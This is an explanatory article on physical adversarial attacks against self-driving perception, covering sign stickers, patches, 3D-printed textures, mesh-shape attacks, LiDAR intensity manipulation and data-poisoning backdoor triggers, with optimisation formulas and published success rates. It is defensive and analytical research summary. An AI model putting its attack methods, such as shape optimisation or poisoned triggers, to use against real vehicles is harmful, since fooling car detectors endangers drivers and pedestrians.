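# Physical adversarial attacks on textureless objects, LiDAR and radar

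## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what do cameras, LiDAR and radar measure?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a physical adversarial attack, the attacker produces such an input by changing what is in front of a sensor, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or an oddly shaped box at the roadside. Much of the research concerns self-driving cars, which use cameras, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) and radar to detect other vehicles, pedestrians and signs. These sensors respond to different properties of an object, so a change that ruins a camera's picture may barely affect the radar echo.

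Definitions differ on how large the alteration may be. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, required a very slight modification, which in many cases a human observer does not notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The broader definition suits physical attacks better, because a sticker works only if the camera can resolve it, and people who notice it may well take it for graffiti.

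### Editing data and changing the world

Early research assumed that the attacker could hand the model a data file. The simplest method of that period takes an image x with correct label y and computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where J measures the model's error and ∇J gives the direction in which each pixel should change to increase it. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down. When Kurakin and his co-authors fed such images directly to Inception v3, a standard image classifier, its accuracy on 50,000 test photographs fell by half even at the smallest ε.

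A roadside attacker can change the scene but not the camera's pixels. Lighting, viewing angle, optics and sensor noise then affect how his changes appear in the image. To test whether adversarial alterations survive this process, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and ran the classifier again. It still misclassified a large fraction of them, although the method used to alter the photographs did not account for the camera. The conditions were easy, with indoor light and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and the test used pictures on paper rather than real objects.

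*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with faint alterations, at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, and the attacks were less successful. Printing destroyed the alterations made by purely digital methods, and the classifier recognised the pictures correctly. When the optimisation accounted for printing and photographing, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The two experiments differ on how much survives without this adjustment, possibly because they used different printers, cameras or classifiers. Both show that success on a digital image is poor evidence that an attack will work once printed.

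An attacker can also send false signals to a sensor. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, separates attacks through physical objects from those that disrupt the sensor with lasers, radio or electromagnetic interference. Signal injection needs a transmitter that can act on a moving car's sensor, whereas an altered object only has to be where the sensor will measure it.

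Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can compute gradients like the one above. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. NIST regards white-box tests mainly as a way to see how a system performs against the worst-case adversary. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar mostly assumes white-box knowledge. They also found that only a minority of studies went beyond simulation or recorded data to a physical test.

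### How texture attacks began

The best-known physical attacks date from 2017, and all change texture, which is the pattern of colour and brightness on a surface, as distinct from its shape.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used an attack that people can easily see. An adversarial patch is a printed image, optimised against a model, that the attacker places on or near an object. They pasted a patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the average log-probability of one chosen class, "toaster". In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a tabletop with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

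As a control, Brown and his co-authors pasted in a picture of a real toaster in the same way. It was far less effective than the patch at the same size, so the patch does not work because it depicts a toaster. The patch also worked against a third-party phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suspected that the attack works because a classifier must give one label to a whole scene, and so labels the most salient item. They expected a system that locates each object separately to report a toaster without changing how it labels the rest of the scene.

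Road signs were a harder target because the alteration had to be confined to the sign and work from many positions. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised the alteration over real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, and over synthetic changes of brightness and position. A mask limited the alteration to a few areas of the sign, and a penalty term discouraged colours that printers reproduce badly. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45", the target label, and recognised the clean sign from the same position. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign succeeded in all 15 stationary positions, from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the video frames from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. Stickers shaped like graffiti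 lettering succeeded in 66.67% of the stationary tests.

These results came from a classifier that the researchers had built themselves for 17 common US signs and attacked with full knowledge of its parameters. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during optimisation. With a partly random crop, the targeted success rate dropped to 70% on average, though 90% of the answers were still wrong. The experiment also left out the step of finding the sign, which a car has to do before it can classify it.

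Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, moved from flat signs to solid objects. A viewer can walk around a solid object, so the same colours appear in ever different arrangements, and an alteration tuned to one exact view tends to fail in the next. Their answer was to optimise the average over views. Let x be the original texture, x′ the altered one, k the label that the attacker wants, and v a random view: a choice of rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error from a distribution V. The picture that reaches the classifier is then v(x′), and the method looks for the texture that solves

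maximise over x′: E[log P(k | v(x′))], subject to E[D(v(x′), v(x))] < ε,

where E is the average over views v from V, P is the classifier's probability for label k, and D is the visible colour difference between the altered and the original object. Maximising the average log-probability is the same as minimising the expected loss, if one takes the loss to be −log P. In practice the computer draws a fresh batch of views at each step, renders the object in each, and changes the texture in the direction that lowers the average loss. The derivative is easy to get. For a fixed pose and fixed light, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so v(x) = Mx + b for some matrix M and background b.

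"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested a turtle 3D-printed in full colour, with "rifle" as the randomly chosen target, in 100 photographs taken from different positions around it. The classifier answered "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. The attack succeeded less often on a baseball with the target "espresso", where the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, which is a good control because the shape and printing process were the same and only the colours differed. Although the turtle is a 3D print, it is a texture attack, because its shape is that of an ordinary turtle.

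Attacks have worked less well in later tests on commercial products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models on sale in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. This seems to be partly because these cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, so the attack has to succeed throughout the approach. Research models are still easier to attack. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the 2017 sticker method to a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinarily trained classifiers, each tested on photographs from four distances, identified the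 sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The paper's own training method raised this to 12.

### What each sensor records

A camera collects light that other sources have shone on the scene. For a matte surface, the brightness of a pixel is roughly

I = ρ · L · cos θ,

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects in the colour concerned, L is the strength of the illumination, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. A sticker changes ρ. On a textureless object, one of nearly uniform colour, ρ is the same everywhere, and the visible structure comes from L, from θ and from the object's outline. Shape therefore does enter the picture, if more weakly: tilting a matte surface from directly facing the light to 30 degrees away dims it by only 13%. A single camera pixel contains no distance at all.

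LiDAR supplies its own light. The sensor emits a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. If the pulse is away for a time t, the surface lies at

d = c · t / 2,

with c the speed of light and the factor 2 for the trip out and back. An object at 20 metres returns the pulse after about 133 nanoseconds, and a change of one centimetre in its distance shifts the return by some 67 trillionths of a second. Distance and direction together fix one point in space. By repeating the measurement over many directions the scanner builds up a point cloud, a set of 3D positions that usually carry a brightness value each. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, list a number of automotive sensors, most of which work at a wavelength of 905 nanometres, in the near infrared.

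The brightness value, or intensity, is the strength of the returned pulse. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), it depends on the surface's reflectivity, its distance and the angle at which the beam strikes it. The relevant reflectivity is at the laser's infrared wavelength, which the eye cannot see, so two paints that look quite different may return equally strong pulses. A printed pattern affects the pulse's timing even less, because it does not move the surface.

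Automotive radar usually measures range without timing individual pulses. It transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily by a bandwidth B over a duration T, a signal that engineers call a chirp. By the time an echo arrives from an object at range R, after a delay of 2R/c, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the echo with the outgoing wave and obtains the difference between them, the beat frequency f. Since the frequency climbs at a rate of B/T, *SpINRv2* (2025) gives f = (B/T) · 2R/c, and hence

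R = c · f · T / (2B).

With a bandwidth of 1 GHz and a chirp of 50 microseconds, an object at 30 metres produces a beat frequency of 4 MHz. A real scene returns many echoes at once, and a Fourier transform sorts them by frequency, and therefore by range. The radar can separate objects whose ranges differ by at least c/(2B), here 15 centimetres, regardless of the chirp's duration. Radar also measures speed from the Doppler shift, and it measures direction with much coarser angular resolution than a camera or LiDAR.

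Car radar commonly operates at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres, more than four thousand times that of a 905-nanometre laser. An object's radar cross-section describes how strongly it sends the wave back, and depends on its size, shape, material and orientation, but not on its visible colour.

### From measurements to detections

Computing an attack on these sensors requires a description of the object that a simulator can measure. This is usually a mesh, a surface made of points (vertices) joined into triangles. A texture is an image wrapped over the triangles. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate a LiDAR by sending rays at such a mesh and recording where each ray first meets a triangle. An attacker who can edit the sensor data can put each point of a point cloud anywhere, but one who can change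 only the object has to move vertices, and moving a vertex shifts all the laser points on the adjoining triangles.

The classifiers of 2017 gave each picture a single label. A car needs an object detector, a model that finds the objects in a scene and draws a box around each one. The boxes are two-dimensional in an image and three-dimensional in a point cloud. Each box has a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes. An attack can therefore remove an object from the output just by lowering its score from slightly above the threshold to slightly below it.

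To judge whether a box is in the right place, researchers compare it with one that they know to be correct. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = volume that both boxes share / volume that the two boxes cover together.

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses the customary thresholds of KITTI, a widely used collection of driving data: 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Guesmi and Shafique count an object as detected only if the IoU and the confidence score both exceed their thresholds, so an attack can succeed by displacing a box as well as by suppressing it. The attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attack reaches its goal, doesn't distinguish between the two. If a car is 4 metres long and the predicted box is exactly the right size but 71 centimetres too far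 forward, the IoU is just under 0.7 and the evaluation records a miss, even though another car with that box in its path would still have reason to brake.

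## Why do printed patches and painted textures fail on plain objects, LiDAR and radar?

The texture attacks of 2017 all targeted cameras, and most used objects that already carry some pattern, such as a lettered sign or a turtle's shell. Such attacks fail on plain objects, LiDAR and radar for largely different reasons, though researchers often group the three together. On a plain object, a camera still records the texture and the model may still give a wrong answer, but the texture is easy to notice. With LiDAR, the ink changes the strength of the return but not the measured distance, and automotive radar hardly responds to ink at all.

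### Plain objects in front of a camera

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues argue that adding texture to a textureless surface "may increase the chance of being detected and defended". They use this claim to motivate their attacks on shape, which alter 3D models so that image recognisers mislabel them, but they did not test it.

White paint reflects roughly 80% of visible light and black ink roughly 5%, so brightness drops by more than 90% at the edge of an ink mark. Tilting the surface by 30 degrees reduces brightness by only 13%. An attacker can therefore control each pixel much more with ink than with shape, but the same strong contrast makes ink stand out on a surface that otherwise shows only gentle shading.

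The paper's own results weaken the claim, however, because they show that a texture on a plain object need not be conspicuous, at least in a rendered picture with a fixed camera and fixed light. Xiao and colleagues started from 3D models of seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas, each in a single uniform colour. In one set of attacks they changed only the colours of the models' triangles and tried to turn each object into each of the six other classes. For every target class, this worked in at least 98.6% of cases against both classifiers. The typical colour change was between 0.011 and 0.013, which is about 3 brightness levels out of 255 if colours run from 0 to 1, as is usual. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as barely noticeable.

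The earlier printing tests showed that faint alterations can vanish on paper unless the optimisation allows for printing. An attacker who paints an object also has to cope with sunlight, dirt and a moving camera, and will probably need more contrast, which makes the alterations easier to see on a plain surface.

People can notice a printed or painted pattern without suspecting it. Vans carry lettering, and bins and street signs collect stickers and graffiti, which is why Eykholt and colleagues shaped some of their stickers like graffiti. The user study in *MeshAdv* does not settle the point, because participants were asked which of two classes an altered object belonged to, not whether it looked altered. The claim that such patterns arouse suspicion is most convincing when an object is uniform by convention and a person or program checks it against that convention. This would apply to a traffic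 cone with an intricate multicoloured pattern, but not to a delivery van.

Xiao and colleagues give another reason, which seems stronger because it holds even if nobody notices the texture. A texture leaves the object's 3D shape intact, so a defender can fall back on the shape, which LiDAR can measure directly.

### A 30-centimetre patch at 20 metres

Suppose someone sticks a printed square, 30 centimetres on a side and 0.1 millimetres thick, on the back of a parked van. A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar stands 20 metres behind the van.

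In a camera image that is 1920 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, the patch is about 25 pixels across and covers more than 600 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the pattern can influence nearly 2,000 values, and the ink determines most of their variation.

For the LiDAR, the patch brings the surface closer by 0.1 millimetres. The pulse returns earlier by

Δt = 2 · 0.0001 m / c ≈ 0.67 trillionths of a second.

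Range noise in automotive LiDAR is usually on the order of a centimetre, a hundred times the thickness of the patch. Averaging many scans would reduce the noise, but a shift of a tenth of a millimetre would still be too small to affect a car detector.

The LiDAR also takes far fewer samples. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, give a vertical spacing of about 0.4 degrees for the Velodyne HDL-64E, the scanner behind the KITTI driving data. With a horizontal spacing of 0.18 degrees, neighbouring beams at 20 metres are about 6 centimetres apart sideways and 14 centimetres apart vertically. The patch then receives

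(30 / 6.3) × (30 / 14) ≈ 10 returns.

At 40 metres it receives two or three beams. Each beam is some centimetres wide at these distances and averages over everything in its spot, so fine detail in the print would be lost even with denser sampling. An adversarial patch made for a camera depends on that detail.

Cao and colleagues (2019) also noted that surface texture does not easily affect the time of flight, and that it was unclear how methods designed for natural light could carry over to an invisible laser. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) ruled out stickers, posters and paint for an attack on both sensors, because these change an object's texture but not its shape and so barely affect the point cloud.

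The radar's response is weaker still. The layer changes the round trip of the wave by about 0.2 millimetres at most, or 5% of the 3.9-millimetre wavelength. For the chirp described earlier, the beat frequency changes by

Δf = (B/T) · Δt = (2 × 10¹³ Hz/s) · (6.7 × 10⁻¹³ s) ≈ 13 Hz,

whereas such a chirp separates frequencies only if they differ by about 20,000 Hz.

The phase of the echo is more sensitive than its frequency. Lengthening the wave's path by 5% of a wavelength shifts the phase by about 18 degrees, or 0.3 radians. But the radar adds up the waves from all parts of the van's back, so if the patch covers a tenth of the reflecting area, the total amplitude changes by at most 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. Turning the van by a degree or two can easily change the echo more than that. The pattern on the patch does not matter, because the whole patch spans less than one degree, too small for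 an ordinary automotive radar to resolve any detail within it.

Ordinary ink does not conduct electricity, so most of the radar wave passes through it and reflects from the metal behind. Foil changes the echo because it conducts electricity, and radar-absorbing materials change it because they absorb the wave, whatever is printed on them.

### How much detectors rely on intensity

It would be too simple to conclude that LiDAR ignores texture. For a matte surface that fills the beam, the strength of the return is roughly

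I ∝ ρ · cos θ / d²,

where ρ and θ have the same meaning as in the camera's formula, except that the light is now the laser's, and d is the distance. A pattern in ρ therefore produces a pattern in intensity, although not necessarily the pattern that people see. Many coloured inks are nearly transparent in the near infrared, while carbon black stays dark, so a colourful patch may reach the LiDAR as something close to blank paper. The recordings in *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of mirror attacks, include a white parked car whose reflection in a board came back at only 0.135 times the strength of the background at the same range. The board may account for some of that loss, but the paper's general remark is that a car can look bright to the eye and still be dark to the LiDAR.

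*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022) describes the intensity image from a LiDAR scanner with many beams as about as sharp and informative as a grey-scale photograph. A driving model trained only on that image performed surprisingly well, while one trained only on the depth image did not have enough information to drive safely.

Object detectors also commonly take intensity as an input, according to *ALSO* (2022), a paper on training LiDAR models without labels. *Multi-Echo LiDAR for 3D Object Detection* (2021) explains that intensity is useful because it carries information about an object's material. Apollo, the open-source driving system that Cao and colleagues attacked in 2019, divides the ground into cells and computes eight features for each, including heights, the number of points and intensity.

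Two experiments give very different impressions of how much intensity matters. In *Efficient LiDAR Reflectance Compression via Scanning Serialization*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2025) took three standard detectors already trained on KITTI and removed the intensity values from the test data. The table gives average precision at KITTI's moderate difficulty level. This is a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms.

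| Detector | Cars, with → without intensity | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 78.4 → 74.2 | 51.4 → 14.1 | 62.8 → 34.3 |
| SECOND | 81.6 → 78.9 | 51.2 → 35.7 | 66.7 → 50.6 |
| PointRCNN | 80.5 → 77.0 | 55.0 → 35.3 | 70.9 → 42.5 |

Detection performance barely drops for cars but drops a great deal for pedestrians and cyclists, perhaps because they are small and return few points, which leaves less shape information to detect them by.

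But this test removed intensity from models that had been trained with it and did not retrain them, so it doesn't show that detectors need intensity. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) trained PointPillars and two newer detectors, each once with intensity and once without. On recordings of the kind they had been trained on, the versions without intensity scored between half a point higher and six points lower. On new recordings from elsewhere, they scored at least two points higher than the versions with intensity. For models trained on nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset, this happened even though the new recordings came from the same LiDAR sensor as the training data. Intensity seems to be partly a source of overfitting, meaning that the models learn peculiarities of one dataset that don't hold in the next.

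An off-the-shelf detector may rely on intensity heavily enough that an attacker could disrupt detection by changing an object's surface, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. But a developer worried about this can remove the intensity channel and retrain the detector with fairly little loss in performance.

Research on shape attacks has mostly left out intensity. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, used versions of their detectors that take no intensity, since they were optimising only a shape. Cheng and colleagues set intensity to zero for every point to isolate the effect of geometry, and describe the reflectivity of adversarial objects as underexplored. Both choices make the experiment cleaner, but they leave open whether a real object's surface would have strengthened or spoiled the attack. Setting intensity to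 zero probably also affects detection somewhat, since scores for cars fell by 3 to 4 points when Zhu and colleagues removed intensity from trained models.

### Attacks through intensity

A few recent studies do use the intensity channel. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the intensity of the points on a simulated pedestrian in the driving simulator CARLA, without changing the shape, and measured how often six detectors found the pedestrian in each of three scenes. Detection rates were 76% to 96% before the change and fell by 6 to 22 percentage points after it. SAFDNet's rate fell by at most 9 points in any scene, while PDV's fell by 12 to 22.

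Changing the intensities had a moderate effect on detection. Changing the pedestrian's outline had a far larger effect, with detection falling to between 10% and 38% when the pedestrian carried objects such as boxes or umbrellas. Li and colleagues did not optimise the intensities in this test, so a deliberate attack might have a larger effect. But they edited the values in a simulator, and there may be no real fabric that produces them.

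*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) reports the most substantial physical test. It used a backdoor attack, in which the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data so that the finished detector behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. The doctored examples made up 15% of the training data. The trigger was a small plate on a car's rear window, coated with titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters infrared light strongly in all directions. The plate looked like an ordinary "Baby on Board" decal, but the detector learned to draw much too small a box around any car that carried it.

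As a control, the researchers compared plates of different materials with paper copies that looked much the same. The attack's success rate, which measures how far the predicted boxes shrink, was 95.9% for titanium dioxide, 78.4% for copper and 37.3% for aluminium, compared with 46% to 51% for the paper copies. Material therefore matters, since objects that looked similar gave very different results. Aluminium's low rate is consistent with the physics of smooth metal, which reflects like a mirror and returns a strong pulse only when the pulse strikes almost head-on.

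Still, paper reached about half, so intensity cannot fully explain the attack's success. Even when Chaturvedi and colleagues left intensity out of the simulated trigger during training, the success rate was 81.6%. Car windows return few LiDAR points, and any opaque plate on the glass adds a flat cluster of them. The detector could have learned to respond to that cluster, with its intensity as an additional cue.

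In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) also attack through poisoned training data, but only digitally. They gave each of the trigger's 250 points a fixed intensity, drawn at random from the upper half of the scale, and optimised only the points' positions. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger made PointPillars mislabel its targets in 73% of cases, a result attributable to geometry because the intensities were not optimised.

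Both of these backdoor attacks need access to the training data, which someone with only a printed patch does not have. Neither shows that a pattern of infrared reflectivity can fool an ordinarily trained detector on the road, as stickers fooled sign classifiers. The physics doesn't rule out such an attack, but the attacker would have about ten coarse samples to work with at 20 metres and would need to know how the sensor scales its intensities. Cheng and colleagues point out that the distribution of intensity values differs considerably between LiDAR models, so an attack tuned to one may not transfer to another.

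### Very dark, retroreflective and metallic surfaces

On most surfaces, reflectivity affects the strength of a LiDAR return but not the position of the point. When reflectivity is extremely high or low, it affects the position too.

Very dark surfaces can fail to produce a point at all. A LiDAR registers a return only if it exceeds some threshold, and since strength falls with the square of the distance, the greatest distance at which a surface is detectable grows with the square root of its reflectivity:

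d_max ∝ √ρ.

Suppose the scanner's maximum range is 120 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of the laser light. For a surface that reflects 5%, the maximum range is 30 metres. Beyond that distance, an area painted this dark leaves a hole in the point cloud, so the paint changes the object's apparent geometry. The paint must be dark at the laser's wavelength to have this effect.

Retroreflective material, used in road signs and safety vests, has the opposite effect. Its tiny beads or prisms send light back towards its source, so the return can be many times stronger than that of white paper. This can overload the receiver, which may also make its timing less accurate. *MirrorDrift* (2026), a paper on attacks with moving mirrors, cites earlier experiments in which highly reflective objects altered both the intensity and the measured range and caused a detector to miss objects. Guesmi and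 Shafique treat the choice of reflective or absorbing material as an attacker capability separate from the object's position.

Polished metal reflects most of a LiDAR pulse away from the sensor. The sensor may then receive nothing, or it may receive the pulse after it bounces off another object and place a point where there is only air, which is how mirror attacks work.

In each of these exceptions, the material changes how the laser light returns and the picture printed on it has no effect, so an ordinary adversarial patch would still fail.

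### The general rule

An attack has to alter the quantity that the sensor measures, and it has to do so in a part of the measurement that the model uses. One can write this as a chain of two effects. Let p be the property that the attacker changes, m the sensor's reading and y the detector's confidence score. For a small change,

Δy ≈ (∂y/∂m) · (∂m/∂p) · Δp.

Physics determines ∂m/∂p, which is large when p is ink and m is a camera pixel, but nearly zero when m is a LiDAR range. The factor ∂y/∂m depends on the model. It is zero for intensity in the detectors that Tu and colleagues used, because those detectors do not take intensity as an input. If either factor is zero, optimisation cannot help. The change in m must also exceed the sensor's noise and cover an area large enough for the sensor to resolve.

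The same rule applies to thermal cameras, which record surface temperature. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced ink with patches of insulation inside clothing. The patches hid the wearer from a person detector in 80% of indoor cases when their layout was optimised and in 27% when it was random.

Altering an object's shape can change what all three of a car's main sensors measure. Moving part of a surface one centimetre towards the LiDAR shortens the measured range by one centimetre, a hundred times the effect of the ink layer. The same movement changes the radar's round trip by about five wavelengths and, if it tilts the surface, changes the shading in the camera image. Cao and colleagues chose shape for their 2021 attack because a single altered object changes both the camera's pixels and the positions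 of the LiDAR points.

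## How can a change of shape alone fool a camera?

An object's shape affects its picture through shading and its outline against the background. Researchers have used both effects to make image recognisers fail on objects of a single colour, though mostly in computer-generated pictures.

### Shading and outline

Because the brightness of a matte surface is proportional to cos θ, tilting a small facet from 45 to 50 degrees changes its brightness by a factor of

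cos 50° / cos 45° = 0.643 / 0.707 ≈ 0.91,

so it becomes about 9% darker without any paint. The effect of a 5-degree tilt depends heavily on the starting angle. A facet that squarely faces the light darkens by less than half a percent, while one already at 70 degrees darkens by 24%. An attacker therefore has most control over surfaces that the light strikes at a shallow angle.

Scattered light weakens the effect. If 30% of the maximum brightness comes evenly from all sides and the rest from one lamp, the tilt from 45 to 50 degrees darkens the facet by just under 6%. The effect also depends on the light's direction, so a tilt that darkens a facet by 9% when the light comes from one side brightens it by 8% when it comes at the same angle from the other. Outdoors, the sun could partly reverse an adversarial shading pattern between morning and afternoon.

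The smaller a facet is, the less its corners have to move to tilt it by a given angle. Lifting one corner of a triangle by a distance δ tilts it by an angle whose tangent is δ/h, where h is the triangle's height measured to that corner. A triangle 2 centimetres high tilts by 5 degrees when the corner is lifted 1.7 millimetres, while one 20 centimetres high needs a lift of 17 millimetres. A mesh of many small triangles lets an attacker change the shading with less displacement, but whoever makes the object has to reproduce finer detail.

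Outlines can influence a classifier even without any shading. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, drew one flat shape on a black background and optimised only its contour. They described the contour as a sum of waves,

z(t) = Σ c_k · e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K,

where z is a position in the picture, written as a complex number, and t runs once around the shape. The coefficients c_k are the only things that the optimisation can change, and a larger K allows finer detail. With K above 20, most of the seven classifiers they tested assigned the intended label in over 96% of cases, averaged over 1,000 categories. For the category "ice bear", confidence rose from 1% at K = 5 to 99% at K = 25.

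Some of these shapes also look right to people. The contour optimised for "tench", a fish, resembles a fish, so calling it one is hardly an error. Their test with single-colour patches pasted over people in photographs is a better example of an attack. They optimised only the outline of the patch, and person detectors failed to find the people, although some of this effect may come from covering them up.

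### How MeshAdv alters an object

*MeshAdv* is the most thorough study of shading attacks. In its shape attacks, Xiao and colleagues kept the uniform colour of their 3D models and moved the vertices of each mesh until a classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

This requires a differentiable renderer, a simulator of a sensor through which one can compute how a small change of shape changes the measurement. The sensor here is a camera. For each triangle i, the renderer computes the perpendicular n_i from two of the triangle's edges. It then computes the shading

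s_i = a + Σ_j l_j · max(d_j · n_i, 0),

where a is the ambient light, l_j the strength of lamp j and d_j the direction towards that lamp. The product d_j · n_i is the cosine from the shading rule, and the maximum ensures that a lamp behind the triangle adds nothing. The renderer multiplies s_i by the triangle's own colour and projects the result onto the image. In a shape attack the colour stays fixed, so every change in the picture comes from the angles of the triangles and from where they appear in the image. To keep the calculation simple, Xiao and colleagues left out shadows and light that bounces from one surface to another.

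The chain rule then leads from the classifier's error L back through the image I to the position v of a vertex. For shading, it gives

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂I) · (∂I/∂n) · (∂n/∂v).

The last factor is how much a triangle tilts per unit of movement, and smaller triangles tilt more. A pixel at the object's outline switches abruptly from background to object, so the software approximates that part of the derivative.

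If the optimisation only had to fool the classifier, it could push single vertices out into spikes. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimised

L_total = L_adv + λ · L_smooth.

Here L_adv is the adversarial loss, which falls as the classifier's probability for the target label rises, and λ sets the weight of a smoothness penalty, also called a Laplacian penalty:

L_smooth = Σ_i Σ_{q ∈ N(i)} ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖².

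Δv_i is the displacement of vertex i from its original position, and N(i) is the set of vertices joined to it by an edge. The penalty is zero if all vertices move together and grows when neighbours move differently. Squaring the differences favours gradual changes. A difference of 1 millimetre between two neighbours contributes 1 to the sum, while the same difference spread over ten equal steps contributes 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The optimisation therefore tends to produce gentle bulges and dents. In a close-up of the tail fin of an aeroplane that the classifier labelled a bicycle, neighbouring vertices had moved in similar directions.

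The penalty does not limit how far a vertex may move. Xiao and colleagues also use it to measure how much a shape changed, and report averages of 0.00018 for one classifier and 0.00012 for the other. These values describe how uneven the displacement is, so a manufacturer could not tell from them how many millimetres to add or remove.

### Results on rendered objects

The main experiment used 72 combinations of camera position and lighting for each of seven object classes. The classifiers were DenseNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues kept only pictures of the unaltered objects that both classifiers recognised, so accuracy before the attack was 100%. Each picture had six target labels, making 3,024 attacks per classifier.

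With shape changes alone, DenseNet gave the target label every time. Inception-v3 did so 99.8% of the time on average and 98.6% for the hardest target classes. These rates match those for colour changes alone. Uniform colour therefore does not protect an object when the camera position and lighting are known.

In the user study, 49 participants saw altered objects for two seconds each and chose the true class over the attacker's target in 99.29% of 3,820 answers. The classifiers were therefore wrong by any ordinary standard, even though some of the objects looked dented.

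Xiao and colleagues also made coloured maps of how far the vertices had moved. The largest displacements appeared at edges and other strongly curved places close to the camera, though they did not measure how strongly displacement and curvature were correlated. They argue that moving a vertex in these places greatly changes the surface angles, and therefore the shading. The cosine rule may be another reason. The lamp was always within 60 degrees of the viewing direction, so surfaces facing the camera often faced the light fairly directly, where a small tilt has little effect on shading. Surfaces that curve away meet the light at a shallower angle, where the same tilt has more effect. At the outline, a displacement can also replace a pixel of background with a pixel of object.

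An altered object can also make a detector miss something else in the scene. In a rendered room, the researchers placed a model of a rabbit on a table and changed its shape until the detector YOLOv3 no longer reported the table. With another version of the rabbit, the detector reported nothing. They also rendered altered objects into a real outdoor photograph, where the detector missed a dog in one case and a bicycle in another. The unaltered objects served as controls. These individual demonstrations show that such shapes exist, but they don't include success rates or indicate how easy the shapes are to find.

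### Other views and other renderers

Near-perfect success depends on knowing exactly where the camera is. To make the shapes more robust, Xiao and colleagues optimised them over several views and tested them on 20 new views from the same range. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label in the new views.

| Views used to make the shape | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
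|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More views help, but a wider range of angles is still harder to cover. Success falls from 67% with five views over 15 degrees to 58% with ten over 35 and 48% with fifteen over 60, even though the spacing stays at roughly one view every 3 to 4 degrees. Gaps between the views are therefore probably not the only problem. A single surface has to produce a misleading picture from every direction, and the same facets contribute to many of those pictures. The camera on a car driving past a roadside object can easily view it over a range of more than 60 degrees.

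A change of renderer also weakened the attack. Mitsuba is a slower program that simulates light much more realistically, including the shadows and reflections that the differentiable renderer ignores. When Xiao and colleagues rendered the same altered meshes in Mitsuba with the same camera and lamp settings, DenseNet gave a wrong label in 59.8% of cases and Inception-v3 in 60.9%. The target label hardly ever appeared. The error rate ranged from 32% to 83%, depending on the target class. The published results don't include an error rate for unaltered meshes in Mitsuba, so the change of renderer alone may account for some of these errors.

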